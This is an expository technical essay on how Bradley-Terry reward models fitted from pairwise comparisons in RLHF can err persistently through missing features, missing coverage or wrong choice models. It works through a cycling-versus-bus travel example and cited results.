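# Misspecified reward models and lasting errors when preferences are learned from limited contexts

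## How a reward model is fitted from comparisons, and four ways it can err

A reward model is a function that gives each option a number, which is higher for options that people like better. Engineers usually estimate it from choices, because most people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to score either one. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard statistical model for paired comparisons in 1952. The best-known use today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to human comparisons of a language model's responses and then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

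A fitted reward model can recommend the wrong option for several reasons. Some of these errors fade as people supply more comparisons, but others remain no matter how many more comparisons of the same kind a developer collects.

### Contexts, actions and features

Suppose a travel app advises commuters each morning whether to cycle or take the bus. The day's weather is the context, written $x$, and the bicycle and the bus are the actions, written $a$. A comparison, or label, is one commuter's statement of which action is better in a given context. The app describes each action by two features, the journey time and the time spent in the rain, both in units of ten minutes. Taking the bus can also involve time in the rain, because the rider has to walk to the stop.

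| Context | Bicycle | Bus | Feature difference $z$ (bicycle minus bus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Rainy day | (2, 2) | (3, 0.5) | (−1, 1.5) |

A linear reward model scores an action by a weighted sum of its features, $r(x,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,a)$, where $\phi(x,a)$ contains the $d$ features and $\theta$ their weights. Suppose the true weights are −1 for travel time and −2 for rain. On a dry day, the bicycle's reward is −2 and the bus's is −3, so cycling is better. On a rainy day, the bicycle's reward is −6 and the bus's is −4, so the bus is better.

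With a language model, the context is a prompt and the actions are possible responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. The features for such text aren't written by hand. The usual method feeds the prompt and response through a trained network and uses the numbers in its last layer before the output as features. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 of these numbers and GPT-3 has 12,288. A "reward head" then computes their weighted sum, as the travel app does with its two features.

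Most of the theory holds these features fixed and fits only the weights, but in practice the features may be trained too. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, acknowledge in a footnote that the makers of InstructGPT, an early RLHF system, could also keep training the features, and Liu and colleagues say that training the whole network is the common case. This matters because a network whose features can still change may learn one that it lacked.

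### From comparisons to weights

The Bradley-Terry model links rewards to choices. It assumes that the chance of preferring $a$ to $a'$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ a' \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,a')\big)=\sigma(\theta\cdot z),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. On a dry day, $\theta\cdot z=(-1)(-1)+(-2)(0)=1$. Since $e^{-1}$ is about 0.368, the chance that a commuter prefers the bicycle is 1/1.368, or 73%. On a rainy day, $\theta\cdot z=1-3=-2$, and the chance falls to 12%.

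Because only differences enter the formula, comparisons cannot determine the level of rewards. Adding ten to both actions' rewards changes nothing. Features that describe only the context also cancel out. If the app recorded the weather only as a flag for "rain today", the flag would have the same value for bicycle and bus and drop out of $z$. To capture the effect of rain, the model needs a feature that differs between the two actions.

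Fitting means choosing the weights under which the observed labels are most probable, the maximum likelihood estimate. In practice a computer minimizes the log-loss over the $n$ labels,

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log\sigma(\theta\cdot z_i)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta\cdot z_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the person preferred the first action and 0 otherwise. Under the true weights, a commuter who picks the bicycle on a dry day adds 0.31 to the loss, and one who picks the bus adds 1.31. This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The loss is convex in the weights, as Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, point out, so standard algorithms can minimize it. If the fit goes wrong, a failed search for the minimum is not normally to blame.

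The last step is to act on the estimate $\hat\theta$. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated reward in each context, $\hat\pi(x)=\arg\max_a \hat\theta\cdot\phi(x,a)$. Because this choice depends only on the order of the scores, Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model need only rank actions correctly, whatever the scale of its numbers. Developers of language models instead train for high reward with a penalty for moving far from a reference model. The scale then has some effect, since doubling all rewards is equivalent to halving the penalty.

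### Three ways to count the loss

The suboptimality gap at one context is the true reward of the best action minus the true reward of the recommended one:

$$\text{gap}(x)=\max_a r^*(x,a)-r^*(x,\hat\pi(x)).$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward. Suppose the fitted weights are −1 for time and 0 for rain. The app then recommends the bicycle every day. The gap is 0 on dry days and −4 − (−6) = 2 on rainy days. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2 means that 88% of commuters would rather have taken the bus.

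Das and colleagues judge a policy by its gap in the worst context, which is 2 here. Zhu and colleagues average the gap over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. If it rains one day in a hundred, the average gap is 0.02. An app that lost 0.02 every day would have the same average, and commuters would split almost evenly, 50.5 to 49.5, between the best advice and the app's. So a small average gap can mean harmless imprecision everywhere or badly wrong advice on a few days. The average also depends on where the policy is used. If the same app, with the same weights, were used in a city where it rains every other day, its average gap would rise from 0.02 to 1.

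Training a language model against a reward model also changes which responses it produces. Liu and colleagues stress that optimization can concentrate on responses whose estimated reward is far too high, including kinds that were rare or absent in the labelled data. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore limited evidence that the reward model will be accurate during training. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, raises a related objection to judging an algorithm by its average performance over time, since a clinical trial cannot assign patients a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while the algorithm converges.

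### Four sources of error

**Too few labels.** If we ask five commuters on dry days, about one time in eight a majority will happen to prefer the bus, although the bicycle is better. If we ask 101, the chance falls below one in a million. More labels from the same distribution remove this error. Zhu and colleagues prove that the distance between fitted and true weights shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many labels halve it. Their result assumes that the model is correct and measures distance along directions in which the labelled feature differences vary.

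**Missing coverage.** If the app's makers survey commuters only on dry days, the second entry of $z$ is 0 in every comparison, and the log-loss is the same for any weight on rain. More dry-day labels leave that weight undetermined, however many are collected, so only labels from other conditions, such as rainy days, can remove the error. A new context needs no labels of its own if its feature differences lie in the span of those already labelled. If rainy days are rare rather than absent, say one comparison in a thousand, a correct model will eventually learn the weight on rain, but slowly.

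**Reward misspecification.** Suppose the makers leave out the rain feature. The feature difference is then −1 on both kinds of day, so no weight can reproduce a preference that changes with the weather, and the app needs another feature to correct the error. With more labels from the same distribution, the weight only converges to a compromise that depends on how often each context comes up. Surveying more rainy days would not remove the error either, and if they made up a large enough share, the app would recommend the bus on dry days too.

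**Choice-model misspecification.** Here the features are adequate, but people do not choose as the formula assumes. Suppose hurried commuters dislike arriving soaked but consider only journey time when they answer the survey. Then 73% of them choose the bicycle even on rainy days, and the fitted weight on rain converges to zero. More labels from the same distribution do not remove the error, because they are distorted in the same way.

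Other versions of this last fault include preferences that run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) and labellers who want different things, both listed in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a three-item example in which the fitted model ranks B above A, although people would judge A best on reflection. But a wrong choice model does not always do such damage. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) simulated choices that broke the Bradley-Terry formula in a way designed to leave the best-fitting rewards unchanged. With 131,072 labels, the fitted rewards came about as close to their target as they did when choices obeyed the formula. The predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, against 2.8, but that difference would not have hurt a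 greedy policy.

Other authors divide these errors in similar ways. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) distinguishes the harm from a misspecified reward model from the error due to a finite sample. For reinforcement learning from fixed data, Steier splits the error of a misspecified model into approximation, estimation and coverage parts, and adds that there is still no sharp account of how the three trade off. Steier's list has no counterpart to the choice model, because in ordinary reinforcement learning the learner observes rewards directly instead of inferring them from what people say.

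The distinction matters because different faults can produce the same recommendation but need different repairs. An app might advise cycling in the rain because the survey included no rainy days, because the app has no rain feature, or because the commuters surveyed were in a hurry.

### When a gap counts as persistent

Fix a comparison distribution, that is, how often each context and pair of actions goes to the labellers. Draw $n$ comparisons from it independently, collect the labels, compute the maximum likelihood estimate and call its greedy policy $\hat\pi_n$. The gap is persistent if its expected value does not go to zero as $n$ grows:

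$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{gap}(\hat\pi_n)\big]>0.$$

The gap can be measured at a single context, at the worst context or on average, and anyone claiming that an error is persistent has to specify which. By this definition, an error from too few labels can't be persistent, but an error from missing coverage can be, even though a different comparison distribution would remove it.

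Two well-known negative results depend on having too few labels for the contexts or comparisons that matter, under an otherwise correct model, so the gaps they describe are not persistent. Das and colleagues show that a learner who draws contexts at random can, with high probability, have a worst-context gap that does not shrink. Their construction has one awkward context among $N$ and assumes far fewer labels than contexts. They say the problem becomes trivial once the labels outnumber the contexts, because the learner can then label every context. Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy can have an average gap of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. In their proof, however, the comparison distribution is not fixed: one pair of actions receives $n-1$ of the comparisons and another receives exactly one, so the second pair's share shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. If that share were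 held at any positive value, the estimate would converge to the true weights.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Only a proof can show that an error persists however many labels are collected, because any experiment stops at a finite number. The proof requires assumptions such as frozen features and independent labels. In the simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, the error in predicted probabilities under rule-breaking choices was still falling at the last step, from 7.2 to 6.6 percentage points as the labels quadrupled. Their theorem guarantees a floor, which the curve alone could not establish. The simulation shows how large the error is, which they could measure because they wrote the true reward themselves.

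For large language models, the true reward is unknown. Pukdee and colleagues also trained linear reward heads on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. They tested all four heads on comparisons from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The head trained on UltraFeedback agreed with the test labels 82% of the time, and the other three agreed between 74% and 78% of the time. The test labels came from another reward model rather than people, so the figures measure agreement with that model. They are still good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters for a realistic system. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the differences to coverage and to the size of the reward gap between compared responses. This is plausible, but accuracy figures alone cannot rule out that part of the shortfall comes from features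 that express one dataset's preferences better than another's, or from labellers who chose by different rules.

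## What the fitted reward converges to when its features are too few

When a reward model lacks a feature it needs, the maximum likelihood estimate still converges as labels accumulate. It converges to the weights whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the comparisons people were asked to make. This measure of closeness determines which contexts the model gets wrong.

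### Maximum likelihood as a search for the closest probabilities

The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If a fraction $p$ of commuters prefer the bicycle and a model predicts $q$, the divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average extra log-loss per label from predicting $q$ instead of $p$. It is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. If 73.1% of commuters prefer the bicycle, predicting 68.5% adds 0.005 to the average log-loss, while predicting 26.9% adds 0.462.

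The link to fitting takes a few lines. Let $\rho$ be the comparison distribution, $p^*$ the true chance that a person prefers $a$ to $a'$ in context $x$, and $p_\theta=\sigma(\theta\cdot z)$ the chance under the model. As $n$ grows, the average log-loss per label approaches its expected value,

$$\bar L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[-p^*\log p_\theta-(1-p^*)\log(1-p_\theta)\big].$$

Now add and subtract $p^*\log p^*+(1-p^*)\log(1-p^*)$ inside the brackets. The loss splits into two parts:

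$$\bar L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[H(p^*)\big]+\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[D(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)\big],\qquad H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The $H$ term measures how unpredictable individual choices are and does not depend on the weights. Minimizing the loss therefore means minimizing the average divergence, with each comparison counted in proportion to its share of the labels.

Pukdee and colleagues prove this for any scoring function, including a neural network. They weight each pair of actions by how often people compared the two, regardless of which one won. If some choice of parameters reproduces the true probabilities, the average divergence can reach zero, and the best fit is correct on every comparison with a positive share of the labels. Otherwise the best fit is a projection, the member of the model family with the smallest average divergence from the true probabilities.

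The general result is much older than reward modelling. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, set out a unified theory of maximum likelihood when no model in the family is correct, and credited Robert Berk and Peter Huber with raising the question of convergence earlier. Stanford's 2016 lecture notes, *MLE under model misspecification*, give a short derivation for one-parameter models and refer to White for the technical conditions.

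Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows how a wrong fit can be stable:

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[(\sigma(\theta\cdot z)-p^*)\,z\big]=0.$$

The prediction errors, each multiplied by its feature difference, must average to zero, but they need not be zero in any particular context. A model can overrate the bicycle on rainy days and underrate it on dry days, and as long as these errors balance, no small change in the weights will reduce the loss.

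### A simulation of the projection

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem with the simulation mentioned earlier, in which choices did not always follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They drew 16 items at random, each a list of 128 numbers, and used them as both contexts and responses. A small neural network supplied the true rewards, which lay between −1 and 1. In one condition, simulated choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula. In the other, they shifted the choice probabilities around loops of three responses, a mild form of cyclic preference, so that no rewards could reproduce the probabilities. The shifts cancelled for each response, so the true rewards still satisfied the zero-derivative condition and remained the best fit.

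They then trained a network of the same design on between 128 and 131,072 labels and averaged the results over five runs.

| Labels | Reward error, formula holds | Reward error, formula broken | Probability error, formula holds | Probability error, formula broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
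| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The reward errors, which are root-mean-square distances from the projected reward, fall in both conditions. The small difference in the last row is within the variation between runs. The probability errors, which are average absolute errors in percentage points, differ by a larger factor between conditions as labels accumulate. With 128 labels, the error under broken choices is about 1.5 times the error under correct ones, and with 131,072 labels it is 2.4 times.

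This is useful evidence because the theorem describes the exact minimum of the loss, which training a neural network may not find, although here it came close. The simulation cannot show that a projection leads to bad recommendations, because here the projected reward was the true one. The network could also represent the true rewards, so the problem came from the choices rather than the features. An example small enough to solve by hand shows that a missing feature can do more harm.

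### Two contexts and one feature

In a variation of the travel app example, the walk to the bus stop is longer. On a rainy day, a bus passenger now spends ten minutes in the rain and a cyclist spends twenty. The true weights are still −1 for travel time and −2 for rain, so the rainy-day reward is −6 for the bicycle and −5 for the bus. On a dry day, the rewards are still −2 for the bicycle and −3 for the bus.

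The app's makers record only one feature, the time saved. The bicycle saves ten minutes in any weather, so the feature difference is always 1. Call dry days context A and rainy days context B, and suppose 90% of the labels come from A.

| Context | True reward difference (bicycle minus bus) | Commuters who prefer the bicycle | Feature difference | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dry) | +1 | 73.1% | 1 | 90% |
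| B (rainy) | −1 | 26.9% | 1 | 10% |

Because $z=1$ throughout, the zero-derivative condition requires the predicted probability to equal the average true one:

$$\sigma(\theta)=0.9\,\sigma(1)+0.1\,\sigma(-1)=0.658+0.027=0.685.$$

Solving for the weight gives $\theta=\log(0.685/0.315)\approx0.78$.

A weight of 0.78 is the best compromise because it gives the lowest average divergence, 0.041. A weight of 1 would be exactly right on dry days, but its errors on rainy days would bring the average to 0.046. A weight of −1 would be exactly right only on rainy days and would average 0.416.

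*Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that, when choices are close to even, the Bradley-Terry fit is approximately a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds of the choices. This gives a quick estimate of the limit. In the travel app, the log-odds are the true reward differences, so the limit is approximately their weighted average, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The exact limit is slightly lower because the logistic curve bends.

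Any positive weight makes the app recommend the bicycle every day, which is right in A but wrong in B, where the suboptimality gap is 1. The average gap is 0.1 if commuters use the app in the same mix of weather as the survey, and 0.5 if half of all use is on rainy days. As $n$ grows, the probability that the fitted weight is positive goes to one, so the gap is persistent at B, at the worst context and on average.

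The missing feature also distorts the weight on the feature the app does have. The true weight on ten minutes saved is 1, but the app's estimate converges to 0.78 because it includes some of the effect of rain. Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. It does not change the recommendation on dry days, since 0.78 and 1 have the same sign. Adding a feature for time in the rain would correct both the weight and the wrong advice.

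### More labels, more confidence in the wrong weight

The fitted weight varies from sample to sample, and with a single feature difference of 1 its standard error around the limit is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\sigma(\theta)\,(1-\sigma(\theta))}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1000\times0.685\times0.315}}\approx0.07$$

for 1,000 labels. A typical 95% confidence interval then runs from 0.64 to 0.91. With 100,000 labels it runs from about 0.76 to 0.79. Both intervals are accurate statements about the limit, but the correct weight for rainy days is −1, and it lies further outside the interval, counted in standard errors, as the sample grows.

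A small survey can even give better rainy-day advice than a large one. With 11 labels, a majority will favour the bus about one time in ten. If it does, the fitted weight is negative and the app recommends the bus every day, which is right in B and wrong in A. With 101 labels, the chance of a bus majority falls below one in ten thousand.

Bayesian methods, which report a range of plausible weights instead of a single estimate, have the same limit. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer how much a user cares about each of several reward scores from the user's pairwise choices. They prove that, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the range of plausible weights narrows to the weights that minimize expected log-loss. The proof requires independent labels, bounded feature differences that vary in every direction, a minimum at finite weights and a prior that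 excludes no region of weights. In their simulations, nominal 90% intervals contained the true weights 88.9% of the time with 10 comparisons and 89.2% with 25. The simulated choices were drawn from the model itself, so these results show that the intervals are reliable when the model is right, but don't test whether they are reliable when a feature is missing.

The app's makers could not detect the problem with a test that uses only feature differences and labels. White warned that standard significance tests are invalid under misspecification and proposed tests to detect it. Some of these tests use the fact that, in a correct model, the variance of the log-likelihood's slope matches its average curvature. The Stanford notes derive a corrected standard error, the "sandwich" estimator, for cases where the two differ. In the travel app they match exactly. Of all comparisons with a feature difference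 of 1, 68.5% favour the bicycle, just as they would in a correct model with a weight of 0.78.

If developers recorded the weather, they can easily detect the fault by sorting their existing labels by weather. A survey of 1,000 commuters includes about 100 rainy-day labels, of which about 27 will favour the bicycle. The app predicts 68 or 69, a difference far too large to be chance. Overall accuracy is a weaker clue. The app's recommendations agree with 68.5% of new labels from the same mix, compared with 73.1% for a perfect model, but developers who don't know the second figure might attribute the disagreement to ordinary differences in taste.

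### The limit depends on which contexts people label

More rainy-day labels cannot make up for the missing feature, but they do change the limit. If a share $s$ of labels comes from A, the limit solves

$$\sigma(\theta)=s\,\sigma(1)+(1-s)\,\sigma(-1).$$

| Labels from A | Limiting weight | Recommendation | Where it is wrong | Average gap under the labelling mix | Average gap if use is half A, half B |
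|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.78 | Bicycle | B | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.37 | Bicycle | B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0 | Depends on the sample | A or B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30% | −0.37 | Bus | A | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 10% | −0.78 | Bus | A | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Once more than half of the labels come from B, the weight turns negative and the app is wrong in A instead. No mix of labels makes the app right in both contexts, because a single weight can't be positive in one and negative in the other. With an exactly even split, the fitted weight keeps varying around zero however large the sample is, so the app is as likely to recommend always cycling as always taking the bus.

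The recommendation switches at one half only because the two preferences are equally strong. In the original version of the app, where the bus was better by 2 on rainy days, the recommendation would switch to the bus once rainy-day labels passed about 38% of the total.

Even if the labelling mix matches the way people will use the app, the fitted reward may not lead to the least harmful recommendation. Suppose that 75% of both labels and use come from A, where the bicycle is better by 1, and 25% from B, where the bus is now better by 4. The limit solves $\sigma(\theta)=0.75\,\sigma(1)+0.25\,\sigma(-4)=0.553$, so the weight is about 0.21 and the app always recommends the bicycle. The average gap is 0.25 × 4 = 1, whereas always recommending the bus would give an average gap of only 0.75. This happens because the fit matches choice probabilities, which change little as a strong preference gets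 stronger. Raising the bus's advantage in B from 4 to 8 would double the harm of cycling there, but would lower the share of commuters there who choose the bicycle only from 1.8% to nearly zero.

The fitted reward depends on labelling frequency because of what the fit minimizes, and statisticians can choose a different target. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) study how to rank language models from human votes, and note that the usual Bradley-Terry estimate is generally biased when the model class is too small. One of their alternatives finds the scores that best fit the choice probabilities in each context, giving every pair of items equal weight, and then averages those scores over the population of contexts. Suppose half of all commuting days are rainy but 90% of the labels come from dry days. The ordinary fit gives 0.78, while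 this target is the average of +1 for dry days and −1 for rainy days, which is 0.

That average is a fairer summary of commuters' preferences, but it is still one number for two kinds of day. It also depends on how common each context is in the population, and estimating it requires that every pair have some chance of being labeled in every context. An average may be the right goal for a leaderboard, which needs one overall ranking, but it is the wrong goal for an app that must give different advice in different weather.

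### Limits of an asymptotic result

Statisticians normally call an estimator consistent if it converges to the truth. In a review of White's later monograph on misspecified models, Cosma Shalizi explains that the word has a weaker meaning in the book, which is convergence to the best approximation in KL divergence. A reward model may therefore be provably consistent in this weaker sense while the policy is still wrong in some contexts for every large $n$.

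The convergence result gives the estimate's limit, which is needed to prove that a gap persists, but not how many labels it takes to get close to that limit. In the travel app with 90% of labels from A, about a hundred labels nearly settle the recommendation. If the share were 51%, the limiting weight would be 0.018, and it would take about 47,000 labels to reduce the standard error to half that weight. Both cases converge to always recommending the bicycle, but at 51% a developer with a few thousand labels could easily see the recommendation reverse from one survey to the next.

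Pukdee and colleagues also bound the average squared error in reward differences for finite samples. The bound is the sum of a term that shrinks as labels accumulate and a term that does not. The second term includes the error of the projection itself. For the travel app with equal use in A and B, that error is the average of $(1-0.78)^2$ and $(-1-0.78)^2$, or about 1.6. Nearly all of it comes from rainy days, but the squared error alone is not enough to tell whether a recommendation is wrong. A fitted weight of 3 would give a squared error of 4 on dry days and still correctly recommend the bicycle.

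The limit also holds only for a fixed comparison distribution and a fixed family of models. If developers train a language model and then collect comparisons of its new responses, they change $\rho$ and therefore the projection. If they also keep training the features, the projection is onto the set of reward functions that the whole network can represent. The log-loss is then no longer convex in the parameters, so training may stop at a reward function that is worse than the best one in that set.

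## What happens at contexts that are rarely or never labelled

The travel app in the last section went wrong because it had no feature for rain. But even if a reward model has every feature it needs and people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, it can still recommend the wrong action in a context with few or no labels.

### One odd context among ten thousand

Das and colleagues use an example with $N$ contexts, two features and two actions, $a$ and $a'$. Action $a$ is better by the same amount everywhere. In $N-1$ ordinary contexts, the actions differ only in feature 1. In the one odd context, $a$ is worse on feature 1 but more than makes up for it on feature 2. The true weights and the feature differences ($a$ minus $a'$) are

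$$\theta^*=\alpha\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad z_{\text{ordinary}}=(1,0),\qquad z_{\text{odd}}=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale of the rewards. In both kinds of context, $\theta^*\cdot z=\alpha/2$.

The learner draws $n$ contexts at random, asks one person to compare the actions in each, and finds the maximum likelihood weights among vectors of length at most $\alpha$, the length of the true weight vector. The proof uses the case where all $n$ contexts are ordinary and all $n$ people prefer $a$. The log-loss is then $n\log(1+e^{-\theta_1})$, which falls as $\theta_1$ rises, so the best fit makes $\theta_1$ as large as allowed, giving $\hat\theta=(\alpha,0)$. These weights rank the actions correctly in every ordinary context. In the odd context they give $\hat\theta\cdot z_{\text{odd}}=-\alpha/2$, so the greedy policy takes $a'$ and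 the gap there is $\alpha/2$.

To make unanimity likely, Das and colleagues set $\alpha=2\log(N-1)$, so that each person prefers $a$ with probability $1-1/N$. The chance of drawing an ordinary context is also $1-1/N$, and the whole event has probability

$$\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)^{2n}\ \ge\ 1-\tfrac{2n}{N}.$$

With 10,000 contexts and 100 labels, this is at least 0.98. The scale $\alpha$ is about 18.4 and the gap is $\log 9{,}999$, or about 9.2.

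| Contexts | Number | Feature difference | True reward difference | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,999 | (1, 0) | 9.2 | 18.4 |
| Odd | 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 9.2 | −9.2 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, only one person in 10,000 would agree with the recommendation in the odd context.

### Whether the gap is constant

Das and colleagues call this a constant suboptimality gap, written $\Omega(1)$. Their theorem states that, for some number of labels, there is a problem on which random drawing does badly. It does not describe how random drawing performs on a single problem as $n$ grows. The proof needs far more contexts than labels, and the gap is $\log(N-1)$, so a larger labelling budget requires a new problem with a larger scale of rewards.

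If we keep the 10,000 contexts and collect more labels, the failure becomes unlikely:

| Labels | Chance that the odd context never comes up | Chance of the event in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 81.9% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 0.2% |

One label from the odd context is nearly always enough to correct the recommendation. For example, if 99 people in ordinary contexts and one person in the odd context all choose $a$, the best permitted weights give $a$ an advantage of about 6.9 in the odd context. The theorem is therefore about a labelling budget too small to include such a label.

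The proof also depends on the labellers being nearly unanimous. Suppose we shrink the rewards until $a$ is better by 1, which was the bicycle's advantage on a dry day. Each person then prefers $a$ with probability 73%, and the chance that all 100 people do is less than one in a trillion. Once some people disagree, the fitted weight on feature 1 normally settles near its true value. The length limit then no longer forces the other weight to zero, and the labels are equally probable under a range of values for that weight. Whether the learner errs in the odd context depends on how it chooses among these values.

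Also, 9.2 is the gap at the worst context. If users meet all 10,000 contexts equally often, the average gap is 9.2/10,000, or less than 0.001.

### A context that nobody labels

A gap can persist as $n$ grows if the comparison distribution is fixed and leaves out the odd context altogether. At the milder scale $\alpha=2$, $a$ is better by 1 everywhere and the true weights are (1, 1.73). The fitted weight on feature 1 converges to 1, but the weight on feature 2 is not identified: the data leave it undetermined, just as a survey of only dry days would leave the weight on rain undetermined.

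The policy's choice in the odd context still depends on the weight on feature 2. With a weight of 1 on feature 1, the policy takes $a$ there only if the weight on feature 2 exceeds 0.58. When several weight vectors minimize the loss equally well, Zhu and colleagues allow any of them as the estimate, so their definition doesn't determine which action the policy takes. A common rule is to choose the shortest weight vector that fits, which sets the weight on feature 2 to zero. The fitted reward difference in the odd context then converges to −1/2, the policy takes $a'$, and the gap of 1 persists at that context and at the worst context. The average gap also stays above zero if users meet the odd context with any fixed frequency above zero.

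Ordinary fitting methods often apply this rule without anyone having chosen it. A penalty on the squared weights, however small, pulls an unidentified weight to exactly zero. Gradient descent that starts from zero has the same effect, because every step is a combination of labelled feature differences, whose second entry is always zero. Gradient descent that starts from random weights and has no penalty leaves the weight on feature 2 at its starting value. A learner that drew this weight uniformly from the range the length limit allows, −1.73 to 1.73, would choose wrongly in the odd context two times in three.

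A recommendation can be right even when no labels support it. Das and colleagues chose an odd context in which feature 1 favours the worse action. If the feature difference had been (0.5, 0.87), a zero weight on feature 2 would have given the right answer. For a feature difference pointing in a random direction, the shortest fitted vector gives the wrong answer one time in three, because it is 60 degrees from the true weight vector and the two give different answers over 60 of every 180 degrees.

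Outside knowledge can also make up for missing labels. In the original version of the travel app example, the bus is better by 2 in the rain. Suppose the app's makers survey commuters only on dry days. Any weight on rain below −0.67 makes the app recommend the bus on rainy days. If the makers assume that commuters dislike rain at least that much, the app will give the right advice, though that advice depends entirely on their assumption. Steier describes the corresponding limit in reinforcement learning from fixed data, where no method can consistently improve a policy without further assumptions if the data do not cover what the target policy does.

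Labels can also leave weights undetermined within a single context. Zhu and colleagues point out that when each action has its own score, the comparisons must link all the actions together. Suppose the true rewards are 3 for the bicycle, 2.5 for the bus, 1 for the car and 0 for the taxi, and commuters compare the bicycle with the bus and the car with the taxi, but never compare across the two pairs. From unlimited labels, the app can learn only that the bicycle beats the bus by 0.5 and the car beats the taxi by 1. The smallest scores with those differences are 0.25, −0.25, 0.5 and −0.5, so the app recommends the car, whose true reward is 2 lower than the bicycle's. Enough comparisons between the bus and the car would show that the bicycle is best.

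Developers can detect missing coverage more easily than a missing feature. In the last section, the app's feature differences and labels looked exactly like those of a correct model. With missing coverage, a developer can check whether the feature differences in a planned survey span the ones that matter in use before anyone answers it. With the 12,288 features of GPT-3, any survey of fewer than 12,288 comparisons leaves some direction undetermined. Many of those directions may be harmless, because the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie close to a surface of much lower dimension, as Zhu and colleagues note. The check also can't detect features that the model lacks.

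### A bound on the error at one context

Most contexts lie somewhere between well covered and never covered, and the theory has a graded measure for them. Let $z$ be the features of the best action in context $x$ minus those of the recommended action. The greedy policy chose the recommended action because its estimated reward was at least as high, so $\hat\theta\cdot z\le0$. Subtracting this from the true difference can only make it larger:

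$$\text{gap}(x)=\theta^*\cdot z\ \le\ (\theta^*-\hat\theta)\cdot z\ \le\ \|\theta^*-\hat\theta\|_{H}\,\|z\|_{H^{-1}}.$$

The last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, with $\|v\|_M=\sqrt{v^\top M v}$. The matrix $H$ is the information matrix,

$$H=\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma'(\hat\theta\cdot z_i)\,z_iz_i^\top+\lambda I,\qquad \sigma'(t)=\sigma(t)\big(1-\sigma(t)\big),$$

which adds up how much each label reveals about the weights in each direction. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps it invertible. Das and colleagues use this argument in analysing their own algorithm, which averages estimates over rounds, but the inequality holds for a single estimate too.

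The factor $\|\theta^*-\hat\theta\|_H$ is the parameter error, which is the same for every context. Errors count most in the directions where people have supplied the most information. For a correct model with bounded features and weights, Das and colleagues show that with high probability this factor grows no faster than about $\sqrt{d\log n}$, apart from terms that depend on the size of the weights. Because $H$ grows in proportion to $n$ in well-labelled directions, a nearly constant error on this scale means that the weights in those directions are converging. The $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate of Zhu and colleagues is essentially the same result, with an average over labels instead of a sum.

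The factor $\|z\|_{H^{-1}}$ depends on the context. It is roughly the standard error of the estimated reward difference, and it shrinks only if labels accumulate in the direction of $z$. If nobody labels the odd context in the example, the factor never falls below $0.87/\sqrt\lambda$, however many ordinary contexts people label.

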